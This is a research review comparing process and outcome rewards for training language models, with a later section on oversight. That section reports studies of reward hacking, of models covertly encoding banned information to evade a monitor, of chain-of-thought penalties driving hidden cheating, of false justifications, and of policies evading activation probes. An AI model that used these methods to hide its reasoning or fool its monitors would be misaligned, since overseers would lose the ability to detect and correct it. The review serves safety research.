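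Online training, in which the policy collects its own data, can be harder still. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm whose data requirement grows with the cube of the number of steps, under conditions similar to those of the offline theorem. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which the rewards depend on $d$ features. The number of attempts needed to solve it grows roughly with $d^2$ when there are step rewards, but exponentially with $d$ when there are only outcomes.

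These results cover the number of attempts but not the resources needed to produce them. They also concern algorithms that search over possible reward functions, which GRPO doesn't do. Experiments are needed to show whether finer credit is worth the extra resources in a real training run.

### A comparison in a small model

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K's school word problems. Every run used GRPO with five attempts per question and 580 updates, so the amount of sampling was nearly the same across runs. The outcome reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched calculations in a reference solution, with a penalty for answers that had more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference.

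| Weight on process reward | Weight on outcome reward | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 63.73% |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 61.10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 57.40% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 49.30% |
| 0 | 1 | 53.75% |

The ten-point gap between the pure rewards is about five times the standard error from testing on 1,319 questions. But each condition was trained only once, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain with different random seeds. Variation between runs might also explain why a small amount of process reward did worse than none.

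The algorithm averages this process reward's step scores into one number for the whole attempt, so every step gets the same credit. The experiment therefore compares partial credit with pass/fail scoring. Partial credit helps most in small groups. If the model solves a problem 10% of the time, all five attempts in a group fail 59% of the time, and a pass/fail reward then provides no training signal. In CANOPY's groups of 32, partial credit slightly lowered the score.

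The process reward also uses reference solutions, which the outcome reward does not use, so the extra information may account for some of the gain. A correct solution that uses a different method loses reward because its calculations don't match those in the reference.

The reasoning didn't improve along with the answers. The paper's table contradicts the claim in its abstract that process rewards led to more valid steps and to solutions closer in length to the reference. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the process-trained model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the outcome-trained model. The process-trained model's solutions also differed from the reference length by more, at 6.5 steps on average compared with 3.6. The mixture with 90% process reward had the highest share of sound solutions, at 60%.

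### What ten midpoints cost

Methods that assign different credit to different steps often sample extra continuations, and these use many tokens. Suppose a developer samples eight continuations from each of ten evenly spaced midpoints in an attempt of $L$ tokens. A continuation from midpoint $i$ has about $(1-i/11)L$ tokens left to write, so the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}8\Big(1-\frac{i}{11}\Big)L=40L$$

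The 80 continuations use as many tokens as 40 more full attempts. In general, $k$ continuations from each of $m$ evenly spaced midpoints use as many tokens as $km/2$ full attempts. Doing this for every attempt in a group of eight uses as many tokens as 320 more attempts, enough to enlarge the group to 328 or to train on 40 more problems with eight attempts each.

For problems that the model rarely solves, the larger group is much more likely to contain both a success and a failure.

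| Success rate | Group of 8 | Group of 328 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 34% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 8% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 28% |

The continuations give only an imprecise estimate of each step's credit. At a success rate of 50%, the estimate has a standard error of 0.25, so a step that raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points is hard to distinguish from one that does nothing.

Continuations look like a better use of compute than extra full attempts when the developer knows where to start them. Eight continuations from nine tenths of the way through an attempt take less compute than one full attempt, and they all test the same decision, which extra full attempts would seldom reach. ProVer's judge reduces the compute needed by choosing one stretch to test. A developer can also train on the continuations, as Samanta and colleagues do.

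For agents, step-level credit estimated from continuations requires time to reset the environment as well as tokens. If an attempt uses 131,000 tokens, as in the SWE-bench set-up described earlier, running 80 continuations from ten intermediate points would use about 5.2 million more. Zhang estimates that each reset takes from seconds to minutes. At 30 seconds each, 80 resets would take 40 minutes of machine time, although they could run in parallel.

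GiGPO and the search methods that measure how predictable the answer has become avoid this added compute because they sample no extra continuations. Bias is a bigger concern for these methods than compute.

### The ranking at equal compute

Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, tested sampled step rewards on a fixed budget. They committed in writing to their hypotheses and main comparisons before each study, and did 1,668 training runs on six small models across all the studies. To compute step rewards, they cut each attempt at five points, sampled four continuations from each cut, and credited each segment with the change in the estimated chance of success. By the formula above, the continuations use as many tokens as ten extra attempts for each original one, or 91% of all tokens, which matches the share they measured.

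The main experiments trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the harder MATH problems. After the same number of updates, the model trained with step rewards was 1.5 points more accurate than the one trained with ordinary GRPO. But with the full budget of 12.25 million tokens, GRPO made 584 updates and the step-reward method made 50. The step-reward method finished behind GRPO, and the table shows the gap over 12 seeds.

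| Continuations per cut | Deficit at equal tokens | Deficit at equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 14.9 points | 7.8 points |
| 2 | 11.2 points | 5.1 points |
| 1 | 6.8 points | 2.2 points |

The deficit is smaller when measured in training time, because the algorithm only generates and scores the continuations, whereas it also computes gradients for the attempts it trains on. Going by the paper's figures, each update with four continuations per cut used about 12 times as many tokens as a GRPO update but took only about four times as long. If the same ratio held in the ten-midpoint example, the 80 continuations would take as long as about ten full attempts, not 40. GRPO still won the equal-time comparisons in every seed, though these comparisons weren't part of the written plan.

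The step reward pointed in roughly the right direction. In a separate test, Singh and colleagues compared the part of its update that uniform credit can't produce with an independent estimate of the direction that raises accuracy. The cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 means the same direction, and it fell to about zero when they shuffled the step scores within each attempt. Yet in a study with equal numbers of updates, adding the step reward at a low weight gave accuracy within three points of GRPO's, and a high weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. An accurate update direction on one batch therefore doesn't guarantee a better model after many updates.

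The step reward also trailed the outcome reward on other small models, finishing 8.0, 9.1 and 10.0 points behind at equal tokens on Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, respectively. With a 7-billion-parameter model, none of the step-reward settings in a 43-run sweep beat the average gain from outcome rewards.

In three-seed pilot runs, reusing samples raised the step-reward method's accuracy at equal tokens by 7.7 points, about half of the original deficit. VinePPO also reuses its samples, and it finished training sooner than PPO. The two results are consistent because PPO has to train a critic and GRPO doesn't.

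The experiments have limits that may favour GRPO. Answers in the main runs were at most 380 tokens long, so uniform credit added little noise. The step-reward runs also used up the budget after about 50 updates, when they may still have been improving. A larger budget could narrow the gap if GRPO levelled off first. Both methods used the same learning rate in the main recipe, but the step-reward method made only a twelfth as many updates and might have done better with a higher one.

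Choosing which problems to train on was a more efficient use of compute. Before each update, a small predictor estimated the model's chance of solving each of 24 candidate problems. The model then trained on the six with estimates closest to 50% and two random others. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and 0.8 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. Even this gain was hard to separate from the effect of ordinary tuning, since GRPO with twice the initial learning rate came within half a point of the method's accuracy.

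Zhang conjectures that finer credit becomes a better use of compute as attempts get longer, which could change the ranking. The arithmetic partly supports this. With a fixed number of midpoints, the continuations use as much compute as a fixed number of full attempts, whatever the length, while the noise in uniform credit grows with length. But longer attempts may also need more midpoints, and therefore more compute relative to a full attempt.

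There is little evidence from larger models. Samanta and colleagues' reset experiments, which held the number of attempts equal, used models with up to 14 billion parameters. Results at that size can't show whether finer credit helps models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which may already succeed often enough for outcome rewards to work well.

### What the published gains leave out

Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment report about their experiments.

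| What the paper provides | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| A comparison with a baseline that also trains on whole attempts | 40 |
| A test of the credit method separately from other changes | 39 |
| The same model, data and budget for both methods | 19 |
| A numerical figure for the method's extra cost | 21 |
| Results from repeated training runs | 10 |
| No information about uncertainty | 21 |

Another 21 papers only partly matched the model, data and budget, so any gains they report may come from extra compute. Singh and colleagues' results show how much this can matter, because the same step reward was 1.5 points ahead by one measure and more than 14 points behind by another.

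Counting gradient updates can mislead in the same way. Zhang gives the example of CARL, a method that updates the policy only on critical actions and reports matching its baseline with 72% fewer updates. This doesn't mean it needed 72% fewer attempts, and attempts may account for most of the cost when an agent has to operate real software.

The lack of repeated training runs is a separate problem. If results vary between identical training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 2.8 points. A useless method would then appear to improve results by 3 points or more about one time in seven. Seven of the 42 papers repeated only the evaluation, which doesn't measure variation between training runs. Only one of the 15 papers on reasoning reported repeated training, compared with nine of the 27 on agents.

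Gains of a few points are best treated as provisional unless the paper matched compute and repeated the training. A missing figure doesn't show that a method fails, and the 42 papers aren't a random sample. Zhang found no paper up to July 2026 that systematically answered whether a fixed budget is better used for more attempts or for finer credit. Singh and colleagues now give an answer for small models on short mathematics problems, with credit from sampled continuations.

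### What developers' choices can tell

DeepSeek and Moonshot AI said in January 2025 that they had trained their reasoning models without process reward models, but this is little evidence of how either company trains long-running agents now.

More recently, *Improving Multi-Turn Tool Use with GRPO* (Dumitru, Rane and colleagues, 2026), from Scale AI, a company that sells training data, described training a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 3,000 tasks that involve databases, calendars, email and other tools. Each task had a list of requirements, some about the process, such as using a suitable tool, and others about the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged which requirements an attempt had met, and the reward was the share of essential requirements it met. On MCP Atlas, a test of similar tasks, the model met at least three quarters of the requirements on 17.3% of tasks after training, up from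 7.7% before.

This reward gives each attempt a single score, as the process reward in the half-billion-parameter experiment did, although Dumitru and colleagues call it dense. They didn't test outcome rewards alone, so the gain doesn't show that partial credit was necessary. They argue that a pure outcome reward would give no signal on attempts that don't fully solve the task, which make up more than 85% of the total. At a 15% success rate, though, a GRPO group of eight attempts would still include both a success and a failure about 73% of the time. Partial credit would matter more on tasks that the model almost never completes.

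## Whether rewarding reasoning helps or harms oversight

Equal-compute comparisons measure accuracy, but a reward also affects how well people can supervise the trained model. Safety researchers have given developers seemingly contradictory advice on this. Some want people to approve a model's steps, because training on results alone can produce plans that nobody understands. Others want developers to keep written reasoning out of the reward, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its intentions.

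### Approving steps because they make sense

*The spectrum* (2022) argues for approving individual steps. It is part of the research organisation Ought's case for supervising process instead of outcomes. Ought wants people to have the same kind of reason for trusting AI that engineers had for expecting the James Webb Space Telescope to work. The engineers understood its parts and deployment plan, and did not rely on having watched similar telescopes succeed. A developer would break a long task into short ones that a person can judge separately, then train the model on human demonstrations and feedback for each. For example, the developer might split a review of the evidence on iron supplements into searching for papers, checking each study's design and summarising the studies that pass.

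One reason to reward reasoning rather than results is that some results, such as a vaccine's effects decades from now, arrive too late to train on. The other is that it may be easier for a capable system to corrupt a measurement than to do the work.

Ought concedes in its essay that outcome training, which trains the whole system end to end, can almost always beat a fixed set of steps on any single metric. The steps then lose their separate meanings. End-to-end systems replaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing because they performed better. The essay explains why approving steps might be safer but includes no experiments to test this.

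### Limiting optimisation to one step

At Google DeepMind, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned a similar idea into a training method. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on its own reward plus all later rewards. MONA trains action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ only on

$$r^I(s_t,a_t)+r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the overseer's forecast of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. This is equivalent to setting the discount $\gamma$ to zero, so a reward at turn 5 has no effect on the update for turn 4. A step in MONA ends when the environment replies or gives a reward, so an agent's step is a whole turn and may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning.

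PPO with $\lambda=0$ is similar, except that its predictions come from a critic trained on the results of past attempts. If a trick increases reward ten turns later, the critic eventually gives a higher value to the turn that set it up, whereas an overseer who doesn't understand the trick gives that turn no extra credit.

The forecast must therefore not depend on what happened after the action, which rules out Math-Shepherd's labels, VinePPO's sampled endings and any other step score calculated from results.

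### The loan experiment

Farquhar and colleagues had a Gemini 1.5 Flash model review invented loan applications in two turns. The model first rewrote the application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the applicant after reading only the rewrite. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality in the rewrite. The researchers designed the data so that cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time.

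Suppose a correct decision earns a reward of 1. The average reward is about 1.0 after a rewrite that secretly conveys nationality and about 0.7 after an honest one, and the monitor penalises neither rewrite. Ordinary training credits the rewrite with the reward from the later decision, so the one that conveys nationality earns about 0.3 more. MONA does not, so both rewrites earn the same reward. The second turn can still learn to use any hint of nationality in a rewrite, but MONA does not train the first turn to supply one.

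Over five runs of each method, both kinds of agent avoided the monitor's penalty almost completely. The ordinary agents scored higher than is possible without using nationality, and their performance fell sharply when the researchers changed only the stated nationality. The MONA agents scored close to the maximum possible without using nationality, and changing it did not affect their performance.

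The penalty doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed its sign, which rewarded agents for mentioning nationality, but the ordinary agents still encoded nationality without mentioning it. The researchers suggest that the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The reward for correct decisions was apparently enough to produce the encoding.

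Reward hacking also returned under MONA when approval for the rewrite was based on results. A frozen model made the loan decision, and its score became the approval. The agent then learned to convey nationality to the frozen model.

### What a short horizon gives up

A MONA agent can't learn to value a good plan that its overseer doesn't recognise as good. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would be unlikely to produce such a move.

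The lost reward matters only if it measured real success. In another experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model wrote tests that were correct but too easy. It earned more measured reward than the model trained with MONA but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had prompted the model to program badly at first, to leave room for improvement, so the result shows how the problem can arise but does not predict how normal coding agents will behave.

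The horizon can be longer than one step. In a simple grid world, an agent could cheat by blocking a camera and then collecting a reward twice. With accurate forecasts, a horizon of one step was enough for the agent to do the task properly. With noisier forecasts it needed a longer horizon, but when the horizon was too long, it cheated again.

MONA doesn't prevent single-step reward hacking. The programming model could still hard-code the expected outputs, and any agent can gain by misleading the overseer about its current action. If a step scorer overrates filler, a one-step horizon removes the benefit of adding more steps, but training still favours filler over difficult work. The researchers don't recommend MONA for current systems, and their language-model experiments had only two turns.

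### When written reasoning affects the reward

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor that reads this chain of thought may find a plan to cheat that the final output doesn't reveal, and the developer may then want to penalise the plan. Baker and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that such penalties can fail to stop the reward hacking and can make the reasoning obscure instead, according to the summary by Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

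GRPO's formula shows how this could happen. Suppose all four attempts in a group cheat and pass the checker, but three state their intention to cheat and lose some reward. GRPO then treats the fourth attempt like a lone success among three failures, which makes cheating without stating the intention more likely. As with Wang's prediction reward, normalisation gives a tiny penalty the same effect as a large one.

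Google reports an example in the safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, from a small training run that wasn't part of any production model (quoted in Cheng, 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*). In that run, the share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had removed the reasoning from view, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

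Signs of hacking in the solutions also became 26% more common during the first run. If these signs track the number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common, while openly described ones fell by about a tenth. The comparison run makes this good evidence that exposure to the reward suppressed the mentions, but it is one small experiment.

### Graders that saw reasoning by accident

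Developers have also accidentally exposed reasoning to graders, the models that score attempts, in production runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* examines OpenAI's disclosure that this happened during some of the training of several recent models. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of attempts. OpenAI found the problem after building a system to detect it automatically. Anthropic had made a similar mistake with Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes.

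OpenAI argued that exposing the reasoning to the graders probably did little harm. It had no easily measured effect on the graders' scores, and the models' scores for monitorability (how well a monitor can predict misbehaviour) stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also reran the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on monitorability, but it didn't rerun the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood Research mostly agreed, judging that this evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. The remaining concern is that training may have suppressed something rare. Suppose a model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected attempts and the grader marked down only those. The model could learn to stop mentioning them without any change in its monitorability score. The review puts the chance that training suppressed such warning signs at about 3%.

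It adds that because frontier training is so large, pressure on even a tiny fraction of attempts could exceed the training in most published experiments. However, it overstates that fraction tenfold, multiplying 1.5% by 0.1% and getting 150 attempts per million instead of 15.

The review also assumes that the effect of a weak influence grows in proportion to its share of the variation in rewards. This assumption is reasonable for a plain policy gradient, but less so if training divides rewards by each group's spread.

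Hiding the reasoning from graders may not be enough to protect it. Redwood Research points out that training on outputs can also change the reasoning, and that OpenAI sometimes trains models on text from earlier models, which could pass on the earlier models' habits. Developers therefore need to check whether the reasoning can still be monitored, as well as control what graders see. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, will also assess whether OpenAI's training rewarded subversion and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

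### What ungraded reasoning reveals

Outcome rewards don't seem to have made reasoning useless to monitors so far. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* reports no meaningful decline in monitorability from reinforcement learning at current frontier scales. In a related test, described in The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*, researchers told models to avoid certain words in their reasoning or to control it in other ways. GPT-5.4 Thinking succeeded 0.3% of the time when its reasoning was 10,000 characters long. Training on checkable answers reduced models' ability to control their reasoning more than tenfold.

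These results are reassuring about deliberate disguise, but a model that can't follow such an instruction might still learn to leave something out when doing so earns more reward. Control also varies widely, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 36.1% of the time.

Reasoning can mislead even when it has no direct effect on the reward. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that rewarded models for choosing wrong answers suggested by a hint. The models often wrote false justifications instead of mentioning the hint.

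The same article reports a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which one OpenAI model checked another's records for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning. OpenAI didn't explain the difference or give the number of records, and two models from one family may share blind spots. But the result casts doubt on the assumption that adding the reasoning always improves oversight.

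### Penalising or discarding flagged attempts

A developer can avoid grading the reasoning and act only on signs of cheating in the output. Wong and colleagues tested ways of doing this while training Qwen3-4B with GRPO and no chain of thought. In their main task, the model wrote code and could cheat by replacing the function that ran the tests. They compared two kinds of monitor: a language-model judge that read the output, and a probe (a small classifier) that read the model's internal activations. They ran each experiment ten times.

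In most runs, the model still learned to cheat when either monitor applied a simple penalty. The judge-trained models were slightly better than the untrained model at coding, and the probe-trained ones were slightly worse. Both were far worse at it than a model trained without the loophole.

A monitor's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it would work. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes, with accuracies of 70% and 90%, did as well as or better than real monitors that were at least as accurate. The policy can learn to exploit consistent mistakes but not random ones. Four judges also performed similarly before training but then diverged. Training with GLM 5.1 as the judge gave a coding score of 19.4%, compared with 12.7% with an older Qwen model.

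The rewards explain why even random mistakes can leave cheating worthwhile. Passing the tests earned 3 points and code that compiled earned 0.5. Suppose a monitor is right 90% of the time and each flag costs 3 points. Cheating then earns an average of $3.5-0.9\times3=0.8$. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability $p$ earns

$$3p+0.5-0.1\times3=3p+0.2$$

At the 35% success rate the researchers use, honest work earns 1.25, which is more than cheating earns. Cheating earns more on problems that the model solves less than 20% of the time. This fits their finding that easier problems reduced cheating. Without a monitor, the model learned to cheat in every run on the hardest set of problems, compared with 60% of runs on the easiest set.

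Doubling the penalty would remove the net gain from cheating even on problems the model never solves, but it also strengthens the incentive to deceive the monitor. Across the probe runs, stronger monitor signals reduced cheating more but also caused more activation changes that lowered the probe's score. When the penalty was doubled and rose with the monitor's score, 40% of runs degenerated into wrong answers.

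Discarding a flagged attempt removes it from training instead of giving it a lower reward. This stopped the policy from learning to change its activations to evade the probe, but in some runs the policy still found ways to cheat that the probe had never detected. Discarding did not help with the judges. The weakness of discarding is that it never lowers the reward for cheating. With the 90% monitor, the cheats that remain in training all earn the full 3.5 points, whereas a penalty lowers the average for all cheats to 0.8.

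The researchers then applied these lessons to two other tasks, using more sensitive monitors, easier problems, and either a stronger judge or the probe with discarding. In medical conversations, where the model could cheat by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess, the improved judge cut cheating by 23.2 percentage points without reducing performance. The improved probe cut cheating by 22.4 points but also reduced performance by 1.2 points. In biography writing, where the model could cheat by inventing facts, the judge cut cheating by 86.2 points but the probe cut it by only 9.

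The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* claimed that the improved monitors cut cheating from 70–100% to 0%. The November 2026 version is more cautious. It reports that some interventions returned cheating to its level before training, but none removed it completely without affecting performance. The results come from one small model and known loopholes, and monitors would probably have more trouble with loopholes nobody anticipated.

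### Where the proposals conflict

People who recommend "process supervision" may mean scoring actions, scoring visible reasoning or limiting the horizon. These remove different incentives.

| Intervention | Incentive it removes | Incentive that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Score actions | Cheating that the judge recognises | Cheating that the judge misses |
| Score visible reasoning | Reasoning that the judge marks down | The same action with more acceptable reasoning |
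| Limit the horizon | Preparing a trick that pays off in a later turn | Misleading the overseer about the current turn |

Under MONA, an overseer can approve a search query, a command or a set of tests by looking at the action alone, so a developer can limit the horizon without grading the chain of thought. Farquhar and colleagues also suggest letting the agent explain its action to the overseer, but warn that this makes single-step reward hacking more likely.

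Rewarding reasoning conflicts with monitoring it when the reasoning is itself the work being graded. A person can't approve the steps of a proof without reading them, and a process reward model scores the same text that a safety monitor would later examine. The evidence that training leads models to conceal their reasoning comes from cases where a grader or monitor could react to signs of cheating, so it doesn't establish that grading mathematical steps for correctness has the same effect. A developer could reduce the risk by scoring a separate written proof and leaving the model's preliminary reasoning ungraded, although training on the proof might still change that reasoning.

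The two safety concerns also rule out different ways of assigning credit. VinePPO uses no grader that reacts to what the reasoning reveals, but it can reinforce a plan that no overseer understands. A process reward model trained on human labels can avoid using results, but it puts direct pressure on the reasoning. Training on an overseer's approval of each action, with a one-step horizon, avoids both problems, but only for actions that people can judge in advance, and it gives up any good plan they fail to recognise.
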